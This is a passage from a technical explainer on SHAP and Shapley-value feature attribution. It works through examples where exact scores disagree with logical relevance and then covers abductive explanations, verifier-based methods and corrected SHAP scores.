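- People read a feature's score as its importance for the prediction they are looking at.
- An irrelevant feature, which appears in no abductive explanation, has no importance for that prediction, while a relevant feature has some.
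- For some models and instances, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero exact score, or a relevant feature has an exact score of zero.

If all three claims are true, some exact scores mislead their readers. A perfect estimator wouldn't help, because it would reproduce the misleading scores. Only the claim about particular models is purely mathematical, and small examples are enough to prove it.

### A refused applicant with a good rating

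The lender in the previous section judges existing customers by their record with it and everyone else by their outside credit rating. The refused applicant, (1, 0, 1), is a customer with a blemished record, so her good rating is irrelevant. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the coalition values are:

| Features in S | Average approval rate v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| 1 (customer) | 1/2 |
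| 2 (blemished record) | 1/4 |
| 3 (good rating) | 3/4 |
| 1, 2 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 |

The exact scores are −1/4 for being a customer, −3/8 for the blemished record and +1/8 for the rating. The rating's whole score comes from joining the empty coalition and {2}, neither of which fixes whether she is a customer. In each case it raises the approval rate by 1/4. Once a coalition includes her customer status, the rating adds nothing, so its score reflects the effect of a good rating on people whose customer status differs from hers.

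The approved applicant, (1, 1, 1), shows the opposite mismatch, in which a relevant feature has an exact score of 0. Being a customer is relevant to her approval because, together with her clean record, it guarantees approval. Its score is 0 because it raises the approval rate by 1/4 when only the clean record is known and lowers it by 1/4 when only the good rating is known, and the two effects cancel.

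An irrelevant feature can also score on the same side as the decision. This could mislead even a careful reader, who might not be misled by the refused applicant's rating because a positive score on a refusal suggests something in her favor. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a classifier that fits another lending rule, which approves anyone who has an income and either a guarantor or collateral. One applicant has collateral but no income or guarantor. Her lack of income is enough for a refusal, so income is the only relevant feature.

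The exact scores are −5/12 for the missing income, −1/24 for the missing guarantor and +1/12 for the collateral. A lender that took its reasons from the negative scores would name the missing guarantor as the second reason. But given her collateral, the applicant would have received the same decision with or without a guarantor, whatever her income.

### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example in which every feature has the wrong kind of score. A regression tree has two yes-or-no features:

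| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the instance (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x1 = 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of x2. The average output is 3/4 over all inputs, 1 when x1 = 1, and 5/4 when x2 = 1. Feature 1 raises the average by 1/4 if it enters first and lowers it by 1/4 if it enters second, so its exact score is 0. Feature 2 raises the average by 1/2 if it enters first and leaves it unchanged if it enters second, so its score is 1/4.

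Someone who saw only these scores would attribute the prediction entirely to x2. As usual, the scores still add up correctly, to 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

The gap can also be arbitrarily large. For any nonzero α, if the outputs in the first two rows are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores α. With α = 100, the outputs are −599 and 201, and the irrelevant feature scores 100.

### Continuous models

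Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva show that the problem can occur in continuous models as well as in trees, whose output jumps from one value to another. It can occur even in models that satisfy a stronger condition called Lipschitz continuity, which means that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most C·d, for some constant C. Researchers use such limits to train neural networks that resist small malicious changes to their inputs.

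In their example, both features range from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely, and the instance is again (1, 1). For α = 1/4, their formula amounts to

f = 1 + slope · (x1 − 1)

where the slope depends on x2 and on whether x1 is below or above 1:

| | x1 below 1 | x1 above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 between 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 between 1 and 2 | rises with x2 from 1 to 8 | falls with x2 from 2 to 1 |

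At x1 = 1, the output is 1 for every x2, so feature 1 alone again determines the prediction. When x2 is fixed at 1 and x1 varies, values of x1 below 1 lower the output by 0.5 on average and values above 1 raise it by 1 on average, so the average output is 1.25. Steep slopes at higher values of x2 lower the overall average to 0.75. These coalition values are the same as in the tree, so the scores are again 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2.

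This function has bends where its pieces meet. Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to smooth them by replacing narrow strips of the function with polynomials that preserve the averages. The resulting model can be differentiated as many times as one wants and has the same two scores. Continuity can't rule out these examples because it limits how fast the output changes between neighboring inputs, while the scores depend on averages over distant inputs.

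### Why the mismatch is hard to avoid

Complexity theory gives another reason to expect such mismatches. For deterministic and decomposable circuits, exact Shapley scores can be computed efficiently, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. If a feature's score were zero exactly when the feature was irrelevant, one could decide relevance efficiently by computing the score. So unless P = NP, some of these circuits must give a relevant feature a score of zero or an irrelevant feature a nonzero score.

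Huang and Marques-Silva use this reasoning to argue against a possible fix, which is to find a different value function whose scores always match relevance. Computing those scores for these circuits would be as hard as deciding relevance, so no efficient algorithm could do it for all of them unless P = NP. This obstacle doesn't apply to decision trees, because their relevance can be decided efficiently.

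### How often it happens with four features

To find out how common the mismatches are, Huang and Marques-Silva examined all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and return 0 or 1. Each has 16 possible inputs, which gives 1,048,576 instances. In the table, one feature "outranks" another if its score is larger in absolute value:

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one | Total count |
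|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 (99.67%) | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 40,448 (61.72%) | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 7,800 (11.90%) | 43,008 |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 2,592 (3.96%) | 5,728 |

The percentages of functions can make mismatches look more common than they are, because a function counts if at least one of its 16 instances has the mismatch. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 62% of functions but in at most 10% of instances. A relevant feature scores zero in at most 4.1% of instances, and the combination in the last row occurs in at most 0.5% of instances.

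The first total, 781,696, could count instances or features, because an instance can have several irrelevant features. Working through the possible sets of contrastive explanations shows that the non-constant functions have 585,472 instances with at least one irrelevant feature, and 816,384 irrelevant features in those instances. The total is larger than the number of such instances, so it must count features. Between 52% and 56% of all instances therefore contain an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score. About 96% of irrelevant features have a nonzero score, so for these functions such a score is hardly any evidence that a feature is relevant.

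An irrelevant feature can have the highest score. Suppose a bank sends an application to manual review if exactly one of three checks fails and the review desk is open. One application passes all three checks while the desk is open, so it isn't sent to review. The three passes guarantee this result, and no smaller set of features does, so the open desk is irrelevant. Yet its exact score is 11/64, or about 0.17, while each check scores −23/192, or about −0.12.

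Huang and Marques-Silva found more than 1,500 instances, only about 0.15% of the total, in which every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one. But they show in *A Refutation* that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score for any number of features from four up.

These rates weight every possible function equally. Most of the 65,536 functions have no simple pattern, and nobody would train a model to reproduce them. The census therefore shows that mismatches don't require a rare kind of function, but it can't show how often they occur in practice.

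### Six trained decision trees

The six decision trees from the ranking experiment give somewhat more realistic evidence because Huang and Marques-Silva trained them on public datasets. They computed exact scores for every possible input and compared them with the features' relevance. The last column shows the share of inputs for which irrelevant features made up most of the top two (for trees with six features) or the top three (for the others).

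| Dataset | Features | Inputs | An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | Most of the top features are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 16 (25.0%) | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 38 (59.4%) | 0% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 288 (56.3%) | 25.8% |
| 3Of9 | 9 | 512 | 290 (56.6%) | 1.2% |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 1,024 | 32 (3.1%) | 0% |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 331 (32.3%) | 0% |

Across the six trees, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 995 of 3,200 inputs (31%), about three times the highest possible rate in the census. No relevant feature had a score of exactly zero. The rate ranged from 3% to 59%, so it depends strongly on what the model has learned. The datasets are small, and the experiment counts every possible input once, however often it occurs in the data.

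How misleading the exact scores look depends largely on how they are sorted. Huang and Marques-Silva highlight the rejected xd6 input (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), whose exact ranking appeared in an earlier section. When its scores are sorted by absolute value, the irrelevant features 4 and 6 are among the top three, and the six smallest scores all belong to relevant features.

The rule suggested there would explain this result. It accepts an input only when features 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9 are all 1, and a rejection needs a 0 in each group. Feature 5 is the only 0 in the middle group, so it is in every abductive explanation and has the most negative score. The other two groups each have three zeros, and any one of them is enough, so each of these features has a small negative score. Features 4 and 6 equal 1, which counts toward acceptance, and they have positive scores.

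A user who sorted the features by how much they lowered the output would therefore get feature 5 first, then the six other relevant features, and the two irrelevant ones last. The same sorting also corrects the order in the manual review example. Some of the reversals that Huang and Marques-Silva count come from ranking evidence for and against a decision in one list.

Sorting by sign fails for the regression tree, where the irrelevant feature's score has the same sign as the difference between the prediction and the average. It can also fail for a classifier that returns only 0 or 1. Suppose the lender that judges customers by their records makes an exception and approves anyone who has a guarantor and for whom all three original features are 0. For an approved applicant who has all four features, being a customer is still relevant to the approval and having a guarantor is irrelevant. But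 being a customer now scores −0.026 and having a guarantor scores +0.016, so having a guarantor ranks higher in a list of reasons for approval.

### Does a score claim to measure importance for a decision?

Defenders of Shapley scores can accept every calculation so far but reject Huang and Marques-Silva's interpretation of the results. A good rating does change the lender's decision for people who aren't customers. The score measures how much a feature's value moves the average output, and 1/8 is the correct value. On this view, the scores mislead only people who think they measure something else.

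Huang and Marques-Silva reply that the method's developers encourage this mistake. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. A reader would naturally take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained. The refused applicant's rating can neither force nor reverse the prediction in her case, so in that sense it has no influence on it.

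However, that sentence describes the null-player axiom, and the rating isn't a null player because it changes the value of two coalitions. The axiom gives a score of 0 to any feature without influence, but it doesn't imply that every feature with a score of 0 lacks influence. The formula does what its axioms require, but the examples are a reason not to call its result "importance" in the ordinary sense.

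Another defense of Shapley values is that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. In *A Refutation*, Huang and Marques-Silva object that no one has proved the resulting scores capture any particular property of an explanation. The uniqueness theorem doesn't supply such a proof, because it takes the choice of game as given.

He and Shaposhnik, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledge SHAP's reported limitations but defend it by citing its effectiveness, its contribution to discoveries in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigor, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of publications that relied on SHAP.

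Both sides have a point. A scientist can use the scores to choose which genes to study and then test those genes in a laboratory, so a misleading score wastes time but doesn't decide the result. A refused applicant has no similar way to check the scores. Létoffé and colleagues doubt that expert review is an adequate safeguard for complex models, because experts can also be wrong about what these models do.

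### Is relevance the right test?

The claim that an irrelevant feature has no importance can be defended logically. Suppose a set of features forces the decision and includes an irrelevant feature. By definition, that set isn't an abductive explanation, so it must contain a smaller set that is one. The smaller set can't include the irrelevant feature, which is therefore always unnecessary. Huang and Marques-Silva appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two otherwise equal explanations is preferable. If explanations could include unnecessary features, listing every feature would explain any prediction.

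The same holds for reversing a decision, because irrelevant features appear in no contrastive explanation either. In the manual review example, closing the desk would make a review impossible, but someone might infer from the open desk's positive score that closing it would help reverse the result.

This defense shows that irrelevant features are not needed to force or reverse a decision. They may still be important, depending on what someone wants to know. The refused applicant may reasonably want to know that her good rating would get her approved if she weren't a customer.

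In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues define scores as "misleading" when they don't comply with relevance. Under that definition, any mismatch makes the scores misleading, so the claim about importance is no longer a separate premise. The result remains correct, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept relevance as the standard. Evidence that people make worse decisions with these scores would be more persuasive, but the examples and the census don't provide it because they involve no human decision makers.

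A feature is also either relevant or irrelevant, while scores vary in size. In Subercaseaux and colleagues' model, where one feature almost guarantees approval, a score close to zero for each of the other 999 relevant features would suit most users. So a low score for a relevant feature isn't always a mistake, and neither is a small nonzero score for an irrelevant one. The missing guarantor's score of −1/24, for example, is a tenth the size of the missing income's score.

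For numerical outputs, relevance also depends on the tolerance. In the regression tree, feature 2 is irrelevant for any tolerance below 1/2. At a tolerance of 1/2, an output of 3/2 counts as equal to 1, so x2 = 1 is also enough to force the prediction, and feature 2 becomes relevant. Its score of 1/4 is then no longer an error by the logical standard, but feature 1's score of 0 still is.

These objections weaken the argument from counting mismatches more than the argument from the regression tree. With a small tolerance, x1 alone determines the tree's prediction and x2 has no effect on it. Few definitions of importance for a single prediction would assign all the importance to x2 and none to x1.

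### Are the examples too special?

Critics could also accept relevance as the standard but object that the models are artificial. Some early examples treated class labels as quantities. The 2026 overview includes one, a decision tree with three features and the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. For the instance (1, 1, 2), feature 1 alone guarantees class 1, but its score is 0, while features 2 and 3 score 1/12 and −1/2.

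If these numbers are only names for classes, averaging them makes no sense. A user could instead compute scores for whether the tree returns class 1, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Feature 1 would then score 1/2 and the others 0, as they should. But this recoding doesn't help with the lender's classifier, whose output is already 0 or 1, or with the regression tree if its output is a real quantity, such as a price. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva built their regression examples to answer the objection that class names shouldn't be averaged.

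*A Refutation* addresses the complaint that the examples are small by describing how to build larger ones, using an added feature that switches between two models. For instance, a relevant feature can be given a score of zero by starting with any non-constant classifier, copying it onto new features, and adding a switch that selects the original or the copy. For an approved instance with the same values in both halves, any gain from adding the switch to one coalition is matched by an equal loss in the coalition with the halves swapped, so the switch's score is zero. The lender's classifier has this form, with customer status as the switch between the record and the rating.

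These constructions prove that the mismatches exist for large numbers of features, but not that they are common. For n features, they guarantee that at least roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible functions have an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score. With four features, that is about 256 of 65,536 functions, far below the 65,320 that the census found. With ten features, it is about one function in 2⁵¹². Huang and Marques-Silva call the bounds fairly loose. *A Refutation* discloses that NeurIPS rejected it in 2023 and recommends reading the public reviews.

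The assumption that all inputs are equally likely raises a more serious doubt, since real data rarely look like that. The regression tree is simple enough to check. Suppose the features are independent, x1 equals 1 with probability p, and x2 equals 1 with probability q. The exact scores for (1, 1) are then

φ(1) = (1 − p)(1 − 2q)/2 and φ(2) = (1 − p)(1 − q)

The relevant feature scores exactly zero only if q = 1/2, or in the trivial case where x1 is always 1, so a slightly different dataset would remove that result. But the irrelevant feature has a positive score whenever p and q are below 1, and it outranks the relevant one for every q below 3/4, so this more damaging result doesn't depend on equal probabilities.

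The score for the refused applicant's rating behaves similarly. If the features are independent, it equals (1 − p)(1 − r)/2, where p is the share of customers and r is the share of people with good ratings. If 99% of the population are customers and half have good ratings, the score is only 0.0025. It falls to zero if the lender uses only customers as background data, but then being a customer also scores zero, even though it is relevant to her refusal. Choosing other background data can shrink a mismatch or move it to another feature.

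### A limit that doesn't depend on relevance

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using abductive explanations. They ask whether someone can infer from feature scores how a model would behave if the input changed. This matters to an applicant who wants to know what to do differently, and to a developer who suspects that the model relies on a spurious feature.

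Their theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is like efficiency, except that the reference value need not be the average output. Linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. They prove that if the possible models are varied enough, inferences from such scores may do no better than random guessing.

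Even an exact Shapley score may not show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower a model's output. Suppose a model f has one feature, x, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, the feature's score is f(0.5) minus the average of f. A second model, g(x) = f(1 − x), has the same output at 0.5 and the same average, so its feature gets the same score. But if f is increasing at 0.5, a slight increase in x raises the output of f and lowers that of g.

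Anyone who sees only the score must guess the same way for the two models, so a rule with a 70% chance of being right about one has a 30% chance of being right about the other. No rule can do better than 50% on both, even if the score is computed more accurately.

The theorem holds only if the models are varied enough. For a linear model, the score is the slope times the distance between x and its average, so a user who knows the model is linear can divide by that distance to recover the slope. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily meet the requirement for variety. The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that the scores alone can't guarantee a correct inference, but they may still be informative about a typical network.

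They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. For example, an applicant who wonders whether a slightly higher income would help can rerun the model with that income. This answers her question with one model call, while an exact Shapley score may take millions of calls and still not answer it.

### Dropping features with small scores

Developers often average the absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and remove the features with the lowest averages. In the regression tree example, averaging reveals that feature 1's score of 0 for the instance (1, 1) is a mistake. The feature scores 1/2 or −1/2 when x2 = 0, so its average absolute score over the four inputs is 1/4.

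Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that averaging over the data isn't enough in general. A feature can score 0 on every input that occurs while the model clearly depends on it. The next table gives an example. Both features range from 0 to 3, and only the eight inputs in bold occur, all equally often:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 | x2 = 3 |
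|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | **1** | **1** | −3 | −3 |
| x1 = 1 | 3 | **−1** | **−1** | 3 |
| x1 = 2 | −3 | −3 | **1** | **1** |
| x1 = 3 | **−1** | 3 | 3 | **−1** |

On the inputs that occur, x1 determines the output, which is 1 if x1 is even and −1 if it is odd. Knowing x2 alone leaves the two outputs equally likely. Yet the exact scores rank x2 above x1 under the marginal rule, which fills in an absent feature without considering the value of the present one.

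At the input (0, 0), the output is 1. The average output is 0 over the data, −1 with x1 fixed and 0 with x2 fixed. Fixing x1 therefore lowers the average by 1 if x1 is fixed first and raises it by 1 if x1 is fixed second, so x1 has a score of 0 and x2 has a score of 1. The same cancellation happens for all eight inputs. A developer who removed x1 because of its scores would lose all the information about the output.

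The outputs of 3 and −3 cause the cancellation, although the model never produces them on real data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the dataset separately before averaging the scores, so that the average also covers these artificial combinations. In the example, feature 1 scores 2 or −2 on each artificial combination, which raises its average absolute score from 0 to 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average over shuffled data does justify removing a feature. The result also holds for averages of KernelSHAP's scores, even if those scores are poor estimates of the exact ones.

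## Explanation methods with guarantees and what they cost

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result lets a developer identify which features a model can do without across a whole dataset. For a single decision, the strongest guarantees come from programs that compute abductive explanations. These programs test whether the decision could change while certain features keep their values, rather than averaging the model's outputs. They count a set of features as sufficient only if they can prove that the decision couldn't change while those features stay fixed.

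### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value, which certainly forces the decision. It then frees the features one by one. If the decision still can't change, the feature stays free, and otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. For the lender that judges customers by their record and everyone else by their rating, the steps for the approved applicant (1, 1, 1) are:

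| Step | Features still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free feature 1 | 2, 3 | No | Feature 1 stays free |
| Free feature 2 | 3 | Yes, at (1, 0, 1) | Fix feature 2 again |
| Free feature 3 | 2 | Yes, at (0, 1, 0) | Fix feature 3 again |

The explanation is {2, 3}. Starting with feature 3 instead would have produced {1, 2}, so the order determines which explanation the user sees. A lender could abuse this by always trying to free the applicant's sex first, so that sex is reported only when no explanation exists without it.

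One pass is enough because fixing more features never makes the decision easier to change, so a feature that the algorithm had to keep while many others were still fixed is still needed later. Sets that only have to preserve the decision with a given probability don't have this property, as the refused applicant's case showed. If the required probability is 75%, a pass that tries to free her customer status first ends with {1, 2}, although her blemished record alone is enough.

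A second pass would find the smaller set here, but repeated passes can also stop before reaching the smallest set, and confirming that no smaller set works may require checking them all. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this search by allowing a small tolerance in the required probability.

To use a logic solver for the strict version, a programmer writes the model as a list of constraints, then adds a constraint fixing each feature at the instance's value and another requiring a different decision. With every feature fixed, these constraints contradict each other. Freeing a feature removes its constraint. If the contradiction remains, changing the freed features can't change the decision. If it disappears, the solver returns an input with a different decision, which anyone can check by running the model.

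Létoffé and colleagues explain in their 2026 overview that an abductive explanation is a minimal unsatisfiable subset of the feature constraints, meaning a subset that keeps the contradiction but would lose it if any constraint were removed. Programs for finding such subsets come from automated reasoning.

### Which models are easy to explain this way

Some models don't need a solver. For a decision tree, the program looks at every leaf with a different class and checks whether a fixed feature keeps the input from reaching it. For a linear classifier, the program gives each free feature the value that counts most against the decision and checks whether the total stays on the same side of the threshold. If raising a feature can never lower the model's output, the program only needs to call the model twice, once with all the free features at their lowest values and once with all of them at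 their highest.

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, sorts the common model families by how hard it is to find one explanation:

| Difficulty | Models |
|---|---|
| Polynomial time | Decision trees, naive Bayes, monotonic classifiers, deterministic and decomposable circuits |
| Hard in theory, efficient in practice | Random forests, boosted trees, decision lists |
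| Hard in theory, with some practical success | Neural networks |
| Hard in theory and in practice | Bayesian networks |

This ranking differs from the one for Shapley scores. It is #P-hard to compute exact Shapley scores for the probability that a naive Bayes or logistic regression model returns, because they require an average over a huge number of inputs. An abductive explanation of the same model's decision requires checking only the worst case, which is easy to find. A lender that uses logistic regression can therefore prove which features were sufficient for a refusal more easily than it can compute their exact scores.

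### Neural networks

For a neural network, a verifier usually answers the question by trying to prove that the network's output has some property for every input in a region. It calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over the other classes. If the bound is positive, the decision can't change. Otherwise, the verifier can split the problem into cases, according to whether particular units in the network are active, and bound each case separately, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

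De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) write in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that the best explanations of this type have been difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of nonlinear units, except when the input has few features. Their explanations also guarantee less than the definition of an abductive explanation requires, because they cover only inputs in which each free feature stays within a distance ε of its original value. If a lender sets ε to 10% of the range of incomes, the proof doesn't apply to an applicant whose income differs by 20% of that range. And if no change within ε can alter the decision, the algorithm frees every feature and returns an empty set, which is correct but doesn't show what the decision depends on.

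Verifiers can also time out before finding a proof or a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues show this on a small network that classifies breast tumors from nine features, with ε = 0.6. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can vary together without changing the prediction, but finds a counterexample when feature 6 varies too. It then times out on feature 7, proves that feature 8 can vary along with the first five, and times out on feature 9. The explanation is {6, 7, 9}, but features 7 and 9 may not belong in it.

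With a time limit, the set still forces the prediction within ε, because the algorithm frees a feature only after a proof. But the set may contain features that could be dropped, and on larger networks it can contain a great many of them. For one image of a handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units, the fixed pixels covered so much of the image that De Palma and colleagues considered the explanation too coarse to be meaningful.

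Their remedy is to label each feature so that timeouts are visible. A feature is invariant if the verifier proves that it can vary without changing the prediction, a counterfactual if the verifier finds a change, and unknown if time runs out. Unknown features continue to vary in later steps, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the tumor example, feature 7 becomes unknown, and features 6, 8 and 9 become counterfactuals. The total set is larger than before, but a user can concentrate on the three features with a demonstrated effect. In the digit example, the counterfactual features make up only a small part of the image and point to a recognizable change in the digit's shape.

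De Palma and colleagues also save time by testing features in batches, reusing parts of earlier proofs and searching for counterexamples in a smaller space. They report that these shortcuts and the new labels together produce meaningful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units.

Testing the features one at a time takes up much of the computing time. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) measured the running time of VeriX, a leading program for abductive explanations, which calls a verifier once per feature. The test images ranged from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, so VeriX needed between 100 and 2,500 calls per image. The network had only two hidden layers of 50 units, a size chosen to reduce timeouts. The paper's own method needs a single call, but it produces a different type of explanation, and its running time grows faster as the network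 gets deeper.

*FAME* (2026) removes the need to test features in a particular order and runs on graphics processors, which it describes as essential for practical use. It also warns about the shortcut of explaining a simpler model trained to imitate the network, because the guarantee then covers the simpler model and may not hold for the network itself.

### Auditing heuristic explanations

A solver can also check an explanation produced by another method. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva did this for boosted trees in 2019, in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. If someone claims that the approved applicant's clean record guaranteed her approval, the solver returns (0, 1, 0) as a counterexample. The method repairs the explanation by adding features until no counterexample remains, and refines it by removing any unnecessary ones. On most of their datasets,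 the heuristic explanations failed the check for the vast majority of instances.

How much such a failure matters depends on what the method is meant to guarantee. An explanation fails the audit if there is a single exception among all conceivable inputs, even one that no real person would ever match. Anchors, one of the best-known heuristic methods, returns a rule meant to hold with high probability, so one exception doesn't refute it. SHAP's scores aren't meant to show that the top features force the prediction. The audits were a fair test for users who had read these explanations as complete reasons, but they didn't measure the error in SHAP's scores. Marques-Silva still drew the broad conclusion in 2026, calling rigorous explainability with LIME, SHAP or Anchors "a myth".

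### Corrected SHAP scores

An abductive explanation doesn't rank its features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, produce a ranking by keeping Shapley's formula and changing the game:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S forces the decision, and 0 otherwise

The result is a corrected SHAP score. As features are added in a random order, exactly one of them turns a set that doesn't force the decision into one that does, and that feature gets all the credit. A feature's score is the share of orders in which it gets the credit. The parliament example in the first section worked the same way, with parties turning a losing coalition into a winning one. Political scientists call this measure the Shapley-Shubik index.

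For the lender's two applicants, the scores are:

| Applicant | Feature | Ordinary exact score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), approved | Customer | 0 | 1/6 |
| | Clean record | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| | Good rating | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| (1, 0, 1), refused | Customer | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| | Blemished record | −3/8 | 1/2 |
| | Good rating | 1/8 | 0 |

Being a customer now counts toward the approval, and the good rating no longer counts in the refusal. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, in general, a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. If a feature makes the difference when it joins a set S, then S together with that feature contains an abductive explanation, and the feature must be part of it because S alone wasn't enough. Conversely, a feature in an abductive explanation makes the difference when it joins a set containing only the rest of that explanation.

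The scores are also never negative, and they add up to 1 unless the model always returns the same decision. They don't depend on the numbers that stand for the classes, so they work for classes such as "cat" and "dog". They need no background data if the program checks the model itself.

Feature scores are the same whether the game assigns value to sets of features that force the decision or to sets that can reverse it. If a feature completes a forcing set when features are added in one order, it completes a reversing set when they are added in the opposite order. Averaging over all orders removes the difference, so each score applies to both "Why this decision?" and "Why not another?".

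Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change, which bases the scores on the probability that the decision stays the same. On six small decision trees with several classes, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, while the modified version never did. However, this version helps only with models that have more than two classes or a numerical output. For a yes-or-no classifier, it gives the ordinary scores, apart from their sign.

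### What the corrected scores leave out

A corrected score has no sign, so it can't separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it. The refused applicant's good rating disappears, although it would have got her approved if she had been a new customer.

The corrected scores also count a near-guarantee as no guarantee. In Subercaseaux and colleagues' model with 1,000 features, the first feature alone leaves a chance of refusal below 10⁻⁵⁴, but ruling out refusal completely also takes 250 of the other features. The first feature completes the guarantee only if at least 250 others enter before it, which happens in three quarters of the orders, so its corrected score is 0.75. The other 999 features share the remaining 0.25. The ordinary score gives nearly all the credit to the first feature, which most users would find more informative.

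For numerical outputs, the user's choice of tolerance can change the order of the features. In the model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the corrected scores are:

| Tolerance | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

As the tolerance changes, feature 1 goes from joint first place to last and then to first. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* sets the tolerance to 0.5 for the regression tree in which x1 alone determines the output, and reports {1} as the only abductive explanation. But at exactly 0.5, {2} is also an explanation, as the previous section showed, and both features score 1/2. The published result needs a slightly smaller tolerance.

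### Why averages are easier than guarantees

The algorithm by Arenas and colleagues computes ordinary scores in polynomial time for deterministic and decomposable circuits. Létoffé and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute corrected scores for these circuits unless P = NP. Checking whether a feature's corrected score is zero would determine whether the feature is relevant, and deciding relevance is NP-complete for these circuits.

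The lender's classifier is a circuit of this kind and shows why the faster algorithm doesn't work here. Its two branches are "customer with a clean record" and "non-customer with a good rating", which can never both be true. When the clean record and the good rating are fixed, each branch is true half the time, and adding the two averages correctly gives 1. But neither branch is certain to be true, even though one of them always is. Checking each branch separately therefore isn't enough to tell whether the OR gate's output is certain, although adding the branches' averages does give the gate's average.

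Checking whether one set of features forces the decision is still fast for these circuits, but there are too many sets to check them all. Sampling can help, as it did with ordinary scores. A program draws random orders of the features, finds the feature that completes the forcing set in each order, and counts how often each feature does so. An irrelevant feature always gets an estimate of zero, so a feature that completes the set even once must be relevant. But a relevant feature with a tiny score may never complete the set in the sample, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove irrelevance. Létoffé and colleagues show that exact corrected scores take polynomial time to compute for tables that list the output for every possible input, though such a table doubles in size with each added yes-or-no feature.

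### Counting explanations instead

Formal feature attribution, which Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey proposed in 2023, scores a feature by the share of all abductive explanations that contain it, without using the Shapley formula. Like a corrected Shapley score, this score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. It is also 1 exactly when the feature is necessary, whereas a user can't tell from a corrected Shapley score whether a feature is necessary.

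The approved applicant's explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Her clean record appears in both and scores 1, while the other two features appear in one each and score 1/2. The corrected scores rank the features in the same order, but the two rankings can differ. With a tolerance of 2, the explanations for f are {1} and {2, 3}, so every feature scores 1/2, even though feature 1 is sufficient alone and features 2 and 3 are sufficient only together. The corrected scores reflect this difference, with 2/3 for feature 1 and 1/6 for each of the others.

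Counting can also inflate the scores of interchangeable features. In the model with 1,000 features, every explanation consists of the first feature and 250 others. The first feature scores 1, and each of the others scores 250/999, or about 0.25, compared with a corrected score of about 0.00025.

The drawback is having to find all the explanations. That model has more than 10²⁴⁰ of them, and its structure is simple enough to allow a shortcut, but most models' structures are not. A program can stop early and count the explanations it has found, but they aren't a random sample, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't bound the error.

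### nuSHAP

nuSHAP is a prototype that estimates corrected scores by Castro, Gómez and Tejada's order sampling. Its developers used ε = 0.0015 and α = 0.015 in their tests. Marques-Silva's slides define α as a failure probability for each feature:

P( |estimated score − corrected score| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α

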